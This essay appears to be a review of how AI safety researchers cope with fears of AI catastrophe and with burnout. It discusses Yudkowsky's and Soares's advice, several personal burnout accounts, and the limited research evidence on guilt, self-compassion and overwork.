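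The MIRI colleague who had explained the jokes thought Yudkowsky was right to guard against losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU was right to guard against losing motivation. The colleague advised people to try several framings and keep whichever helped, since they know their own minds better than anyone advising them does. That seems right, but they may also need a friend to check their plans. People can usually tell which framing makes them feel like working, but they are worse at noticing when it has made them too optimistic.

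### What he told interviewers

In a February 2023 interview on *Bankless*, a host asked Yudkowsky whether all hope was lost. Yudkowsky said he would keep fighting until the end, and that he wouldn't do so if he had literally no hope. He had some because he could still be wrong in a way that made the problem easier.

He had less to offer when they asked what a listener in their twenties should do. He suggested that people who are good at spotting how a secure system might fail could try alignment, and that good codebreakers could try breaking AI systems. He advised rich cryptocurrency investors against starting their own research groups, which would probably produce fake research. Otherwise, he mainly advised people not to make things worse.

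Yudkowsky was on a sabbatical at the time and felt burned out. He said that going down fighting did not mean he had the stamina to fight very hard. He also described a conference on AI risk attended by Elon Musk, apparently the one in Puerto Rico that had encouraged Soares. Yudkowsky had hoped it would be a turning point, but it led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible result. In 2015 he cried about it late at night, then went back to work.

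In the same interview Yudkowsky said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. A month later he called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*. In another interview he explained that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that it seemed undignified not even to try to say what should be done. By then he had heard that ordinary people were more open to it than the people he usually talked to. Even if a moratorium never happens, he had nearly overlooked a possible out, much as Ladish's critics warned.

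### Three ways to stay sane

In December 2025, at the request of Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team, Yudkowsky described how he copes. He warned repeatedly that his methods would probably not work for others.

Yudkowsky's oldest method is to refuse to act out a cliché. He writes fiction, and he finds it predictable and dull when a character goes mad as the world ends. At about nine he decided not to grow up like Raistlin Majere, the bitter, brilliant wizard of the *Dragonlance* fantasy novels. An intelligent character would not worsen their own distress to make a scene more dramatic, so he tries not to either. Soares makes a similar point in his essay on the grim-o-meter. A reader who notices they are composing a despairing speech in their head could ask whether the speech would help with anything. But one commenter pointed out that many bad ways of coping are quiet and rarely appear in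 fiction, such as avoiding bad news or treating anyone who brings it with contempt.

Yudkowsky also refuses to make the catastrophe about himself. He once met someone who believed they were about to build a general AI and who, after talking to him, began agonising over having almost destroyed the world. The person had been nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky thinks that even if they had, the danger to the world would have mattered more than their remorse. After his own early efforts to speed up AI, he reviewed what he had done wrong, changed how he made decisions, and went back to work without making a show of regret. This is close to Soares's advice to study a failure instead of punishing it, and it suits guilty readers as well as despairing ones. Yudkowsky still paid attention to his own condition, and took time off when he was burned out.

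Finally, Yudkowsky simply decides to stay sane. He explains how by describing a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, treats the picture as a plan even though it feels like a prediction, and lets it turn into movement.

Suppose a woman has got up with her alarm on only one of the last ten mornings. If she bets on tomorrow, she should put her chance at about 10%. She can believe this and still picture herself standing up when the alarm rings. If she instead falsely convinces herself that the chance is 90%, she may schedule an early meeting and miss it. Yudkowsky admits that such self-deception sometimes works, but he thinks people can get the benefit without it.

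Yudkowsky handles the end of the world in the same way. He avoids rehearsing a breakdown, because he thinks that people who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart may be instructing themselves to do so. He does not predict that he will never break down.

Yudkowsky limits the claim. He thinks some suffering may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, which hurts regardless of what the person expects. If someone is acting strangely because of a problem with their brain chemistry, medication may be the best remedy. He calls doing crazy things because the world is ending a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn to stop. He doesn't mean that they should feel bad for having failed to.

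The limits matter because a person who lies awake with a racing heart after reading about AI isn't performing for anyone and probably never planned to feel that way. Refusing to rehearse a breakdown might keep them from feeling worse, but it may not help them sleep. They could also easily take "skill issue" as an accusation, despite his explanation, and feel guilty about being anxious.

Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk, and the advice helped him realise that he could choose not to, although he still considers himself fairly dramatic. He is only one reader, and he had asked for the post because he already found such advice useful. Yudkowsky tells readers who can't find in themselves what he describes to work out their own methods, rather than search until something seems to fit.

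### Knowing what to do

The writer Kaj Sotala objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do, and that people may not know what a sane response to the end of the world would be because it is so unlike anything they have prepared for. Someone who found meaning in the hope of leaving a mark on a lasting world, for example, can avoid every cliché and still have no idea how to spend the year.

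The reply to Sotala was that the basic plan is "Stay still, die quietly", which is better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of a better plan can switch to it. This is a fair minimum for someone tempted by panic or violence, but it is little use to the person Sotala described, who was not about to do anything crazy and wanted a reason to do something. The 2022 post is more useful to them because it gives them a goal toward which even a little progress counts.

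*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published three months earlier, offers a more definite plan. The hope in its fourteenth chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", is that people can delay superintelligent AI everywhere until someone can guarantee its alignment. The reviewer in *Book Review* calls this "a message of hope", because humanity can still choose a different path. MIRI added a draft treaty and answers to readers' questions about each chapter online. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, from the University of Texas, raises many of the same worries but is less optimistic about achieving such a delay.

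A campaign for a treaty gives ordinary readers something to do that needs no talent for alignment research. But it brings back the motivation problem, since one person's letter to a politician barely changes the chance of a treaty. Someone who writes the letter expecting to win may be crushed if the treaty fails. Yudkowsky's advice from 2022 would be to write it anyway and take satisfaction in having slightly improved the odds.

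## How researchers have used the advice, and its relation to burnout

In April 2022, the month of the "Death with Dignity" post, many people on LessWrong wrote about how they were coping, and this led two readers to start collecting what they wrote. In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) list dozens of posts, some about wellbeing and others about determination. They expanded the list a year later. They recommend "Replacing Guilt" to any reader and call it a "foundational sequence" that has helped many people on the site with guilt, sorrow and impostor syndrome, though they don't say how many or how they know.

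They also list the fourth part of the series separately, among posts for people in despair about AI, although Soares had warned that it might not help such people. They do tell readers that an approach can suit one person and harm another. But Soares's warning is in the first essay of the part and the passage they quote is from the last, so a despairing reader who went straight to the quoted essay would miss his warning.

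*Replacing Guilt [Atlas Fellowship]* is a LessWrong reading list for a programme for talented teenagers, and promises ways to build a better future "without falling apart in the process". An effective altruism book club in New York chose *Replacing Guilt* for January 2023. Niel Bowerman wrote on Goodreads that he would stop relying on willpower and arrange his surroundings instead, for example by keeping games off his computer and blocking his Facebook newsfeed.

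People who work on AI risk have mostly mentioned the advice in passing. Ladish, who wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, says he detached his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping him. A commenter on his post needed a period of mourning, which they date to October 2017, but didn't think mourning was the right mood for day-to-day tasks. The commenter seems to have used something like Yudkowsky's framing to accept the situation and something like Ladish's to work on it.

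*Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering popular with LessWrong readers, quotes the "dignity" passage more narrowly, to address people's feelings about a small chance of survival. It suggests that such a chance can feel like zero even when it still matters to their decisions, and compares this to underflow in computing, where a number too small for the machine to store becomes zero. The speech offers dignity as a remedy for the feeling.

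Raymond Arnold, who gives the most direct report of using the methods Yudkowsky described, says he periodically turns down his sense of drama with help from several pieces of Yudkowsky's writing. So even a reader who liked the advice had to decide to stay sane more than once.

### Making room for dread

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, which the LessWrong writer Ruby posted in April 2025, gives different advice. Ruby guesses that things have perhaps a 3% or 5% chance of going well, and compares living with those odds to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness. Ruby had become a parent the year before.

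Ruby's method starts with refusing to believe anything more comfortable than the evidence supports, and refusing to use distractions to avoid thinking about that evidence. When dread comes, Ruby lets it stay, because Ruby thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting one makes it worse. The last step is to pursue whatever good things are still available, now and in the future. Ruby's example is a man who couldn't afford to travel and ate at foreign restaurants in his own city instead. A parent can enjoy dinner with a small daughter while feeling dread, and the dread may fade sooner if the parent doesn't try to get rid of it.

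This draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. It offers more than Yudkowsky's methods to someone who lies awake with a racing heart, because it doesn't require them to have chosen the feeling. It also doesn't fit well with Soares's grim-o-meter, because Soares would set the gauge by the work in front of him, while Ruby is wary of changing a feeling by turning attention away from its cause.

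Ruby expects to think about AI doom too much rather than too little, and accepts being hurt a bit by it, because most people barely think about it at all. That is a poor rule for someone who already can't think about anything else. For them, Ruby suggests exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### A breakdown after reading the series

Tessa had already read "Replacing Guilt" when she had a breakdown in mid-2018. She was an engineer who ran biosecurity events in her spare time, so she worked outside AI safety, but she was under the kind of pressure Soares describes. She writes in *Aiming for the minimum of self-care is dangerous* that she had accepted she couldn't be miserable all the time and would need some room for friends and hobbies, but then tried to work out how little she could get away with.

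She recorded her time in half-hour blocks on a colour-coded spreadsheet and despaired at the weeks that seemed to have done little good. She began cancelling plans with friends unless they could work side by side. By the time she broke down, she was suicidally depressed and still sure she spent far too much time looking after herself. She nearly went into hospital and spent a month under her family's supervision.

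Tessa thinks that people who aim for a minimum keep lowering it. Someone who tries sleeping seven hours instead of eight and feels fine has gained an hour. But if they want the least sleep they can manage, they have learned only that it is seven hours or less, so they next try six and a half. A therapist told her that she thought about time the way some anorexic patients think about weight, since they reach a target and then wonder about losing another five pounds. A person at the minimum also has nothing in reserve for disruptions, which in Tessa's case included a change of medication that her psychiatrist had advised.

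Her account shows that someone can read the series and still break down. It doesn't show that the method fails when people follow it, because she doesn't say which parts she tried, and she considers her attitude to time only one of several causes. But a person could aim for Soares's ideal of the fastest sustainable pace and still make her mistake, because that pace includes only the least rest a person can survive on. His comparison with a family's food budget is safer, provided the person sets the budget generously and then stops reconsidering it.

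Tessa recommends spending the effort on choosing better work. If some projects do a hundred times as much good as others, a researcher's choice of thesis topic matters far more than whether the thesis takes four years or five. This undermines the cinema calculation, which treats every hour as equally valuable.

Under her post, a reader who had found some of the discussion hard to take recommended "Replacing Guilt" to others in the same state.

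### Whether the advice does harm

There is little evidence that the advice causes burnout. Three readers told Soares he had broken their motivation, but he doesn't report that they were exhausted or ill.

The best-known complaint about Yudkowsky is second-hand. In the comments on his post, Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher who had told him the day before that their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky constantly saying that every plan will fail. Ladish was confident that the effect was real but unsure how large it was, and he was defending his own slogan at the time. The researcher was complaining about Yudkowsky's criticism of research plans, not his advice on coping. But the two are hard to separate, since Yudkowsky offers comfort in the "dignity" post only after arguing that nearly every plan will fail.

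Of the 300 Goodreads ratings of Soares's book, 260 are four or five stars. The ratings are weak evidence about harm, because people who abandon a self-help book, or feel worse after it, may be less likely to rate it. Some admirers also included warnings. A reviewer called Gavin advised people not to read it without "lots of slack, support, and stomach for horrible facts". Je Qin Chooi found about a dozen useful ideas in it but, with the three broken motivation systems in mind, couldn't rule out that it was a "memetic hazard", meaning an idea that harms people who absorb it.

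Another reviewer, Tristan Williams, had a milder complaint that may apply to more people. He found the case against "should" powerful but saw little guidance on how to act on it, and he thought the advice suited readers whose emotions follow their reasoning. He didn't expect to live very differently after reading it.

### Burnout without overwork

In his essay on overwork, Soares attributes burnout to going too fast for too long. Several people who have burned out while trying to do good explain it differently and put less weight on how many hours they worked.

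Logan Strohl (2023), in *My Model Of EA Burnout*, argues that people burn out when they spend a long time serving values they think they should have, at the expense of the ones they do have. Suppose someone cares about novelty, beauty and excitement as well as the wellbeing of others. They learn that everyone might die in an AI catastrophe, and reason correctly that none of their values can be satisfied if that happens. They then decide that they ought to care about impact and collaboration, and change their career, friends and hobbies to match. They give up designing computer games, which they loved, because games don't save the world. For Strohl, a value is whatever moves a person to act, so a value they only believe they have gives them no energy. After a few years they can't make themselves do anything, even in their free time. Strohl, who has been through this, thinks recovery takes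 years, perhaps a decade.

This person could follow Soares's second step and still burn out. If they imagine dropping their work on AI, part of them objects for a good reason: they don't want everyone to die. So they keep the work. They have learned that they care about the outcome, but not whether anything in an ordinary working day will keep them going. Caring about the outcome is enough to keep a parent up one night with a sick child, but it may not sustain someone through ten years of work whose results nobody can see.

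Anna Salamon, who teaches rationality workshops, describes willpower as a form of credit. In *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout*, the conscious part of the mind makes plans, and the rest of the mind goes along with them as long as earlier plans have brought it things it wants. Someone may use willpower to go on a series of disappointing first dates, then regain more than they used when they meet a good partner. Burnout happens when too many plans bring the rest of the mind nothing it wants and the credit runs out. The researcher with the unfinished analysis might keep promising herself a proper break once it is done, then start on the next task instead. Soares's advice to avoid relying on willpower would help her use less credit, but only the break, or some work she enjoys, would restore it.

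Salamon sees one advantage in having almost no willpower left, which is that a person can find out what they do without it. When she returned to the model later, she still used it about once a week but thought it was incomplete, partly because it didn't explain how caring can unite a person for a long time in the service of something outside themselves. That kind of caring is close to what Soares means by intrinsic motivation, so the two theories may each supply something the other lacks.

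Stefan Torges (2026), in *You're not burning out because you're tired*, builds on Salamon and asks why people don't leave before the credit runs out. Most people in a bad job try to improve it and then quit. Torges stayed for about two years while things got slightly better and then worse again. One day he sat down at the office and suddenly couldn't work. He thinks people in effective altruism often feel unable to leave because the work has become their identity or colleagues keep telling them how much they are needed. He suggests that they ask whoever is in charge to plan for their departure, which makes leaving seem possible even if they stay.

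Torges overstates his case when he says that holidays and exercise miss the point, since people who could simply rest more wouldn't be burning out. Tessa couldn't simply rest more either, but a lack of rest was a large part of her problem. His description of the aftermath is still a useful warning. He spent his days on chess, video games and YouTube, and taking out the bins felt like a major task. From outside, this looks much like the researcher's late-night videos, but leaving the laptop in the kitchen would not have helped him.

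In *the true goal fallacy*, Adam Shimi (2025) attributes his guilt to a mistake about his job. He had been promoted to lead a team working on a problem he describes as one of "extinction scale", and he believed the team had one correct goal that he had to discover. He would choose a goal, find reasons to doubt it, and switch within weeks, feeling sickeningly guilty for not getting it right. A boss told him that nobody was hiding the answer from him, but he burned out and gave up the post before he understood this.

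Soares's advice to study a failure could have made things worse for Shimi, because studying the problem was how he avoided deciding. It helped him to choose a reasonable goal and keep it long enough to learn from the results. His example is the engineers who designed an unmanned Moon lander in the 1960s, when nobody knew whether the surface was powder, boulders or sharp crystals. Phyllis Buwalda specified a surface like the desert of the American Southwest so that they could start work. She argued that if the real surface was much worse, nobody would be spending much time on the Moon anyway.

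Buwalda's assumption sounds like the convenient ones Yudkowsky warns against, but she made it openly, had some evidence for it from the smoother parts of the Earth, and could expect a landing to test it. A researcher who picks a goal this way should write down what it assumes, to avoid adding more convenient assumptions without noticing.

These writers all explain burnout partly from their own experience, and some have read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Strohl added a note that the model was incomplete and that burnout probably has other causes. People may well burn out in more than one way, and then Soares's account would be right about some of them.

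### Effort in an emergency

These accounts leave open whether burning out could be worth it. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, argues that it is not for most people who work on AI. Working to exhaustion means getting less done later, so it makes sense only if the extra work now is worth more than the work lost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher works 60 hours a week for a year, is too burned out to work in the second year, and manages 30 hours a week in the third. At 50 weeks a year, that comes to 4,500 hours. A colleague who works a steady 40 hours a week works 6,000. The first researcher has worked more total hours for the first 18 months, so the 60-hour weeks get more done only if the work stops mattering before then. Few people know that their own work will stop mattering that soon, even if they expect an AI catastrophe soon.

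People can also borrow from the future without working long hours. In about 2016 Salamon wanted a child, but she expected powerful AI soon and thought she could help make it safe, so she decided to wait. She questioned her feelings with every technique she knew and asked the people around her, who mostly saw nothing wrong, then or a few years later. She came to believe the decision had led to a kind of "bleached out depression" in which she found it hard to care about anything. Her experience is a reason for caution about the advice to try several framings and keep whichever helps, because she missed the harm for years despite examining her feelings and asking others.

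Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked Salamon's post but thought many people needed to hear something closer to the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves and wouldn't break if they tried something harder. He also objected to writing that links not worrying about extinction with words like "healthy" and "grounded" without arguing that the worry is mistaken. After reading about her depression, he moved towards her view on having children.

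*A simple argument for trying less hard* (Elias Schmied, 2026) gives a reason for restraint that would apply even to people who could never burn out. Work on AI safety can do harm, for example by provoking bad regulation or speeding up AI development, so people need to notice when their project is making things worse. Schmied thinks that the harder they push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence in its favour and the less time they have to question it. He cites no study to support this. One commenter replied that careful reflection is also trying hard, so the advice should be to push less hard in a direction chosen beforehand. Both versions of the advice count against Soares's praise of fourteen-hour days and support Yudkowsky's demand that people keep track of their real situation.

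### What studies have tested

Psychologists use the term "introjected motivation" for what Soares calls guilt-based motivation. They contrast it with identified motivation, in which a person acts because they value the result. Soares's "intrinsic motivation" is closer to identified motivation than to what psychologists call intrinsic motivation. A questionnaire can show whether people who work out of guilt are more burned out than those who work for the result, but it can't show by itself that guilt is the cause, because exhausted people get less done and may feel guilty about that.

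Experiments on self-compassion come closer to testing Soares's third step, which is to study a failure instead of punishing yourself for it. In *Self-Compassion Increases Self-Improvement Motivation* (2012), Juliana Breines and Serena Chen gave students a difficult test, on which they did badly. Students encouraged to be kind to themselves about it then studied longer for a second test than students who received a self-esteem boost or no encouragement. This is some evidence that people don't need to punish themselves to improve. But the experiment lasted a single session with little at stake, and it didn't measure burnout.

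Nobody seems to have run a trial of "Replacing Guilt" or of Yudkowsky's methods. A useful trial would randomly assign guilt-driven volunteers to start the series now or a year later, then compare the two groups' exhaustion, their output and how much they still cared about the work. It would need to keep following people who gave up on the essays.

There also seems to be no published survey from 2025 or 2026 of burnout among AI safety workers. In June 2026 the organisers of a survey on the psychological challenges of high-impact work were asking effective altruists to take part. Until someone publishes figures for AI safety workers, nobody can say whether they burn out more often than people in other demanding jobs.
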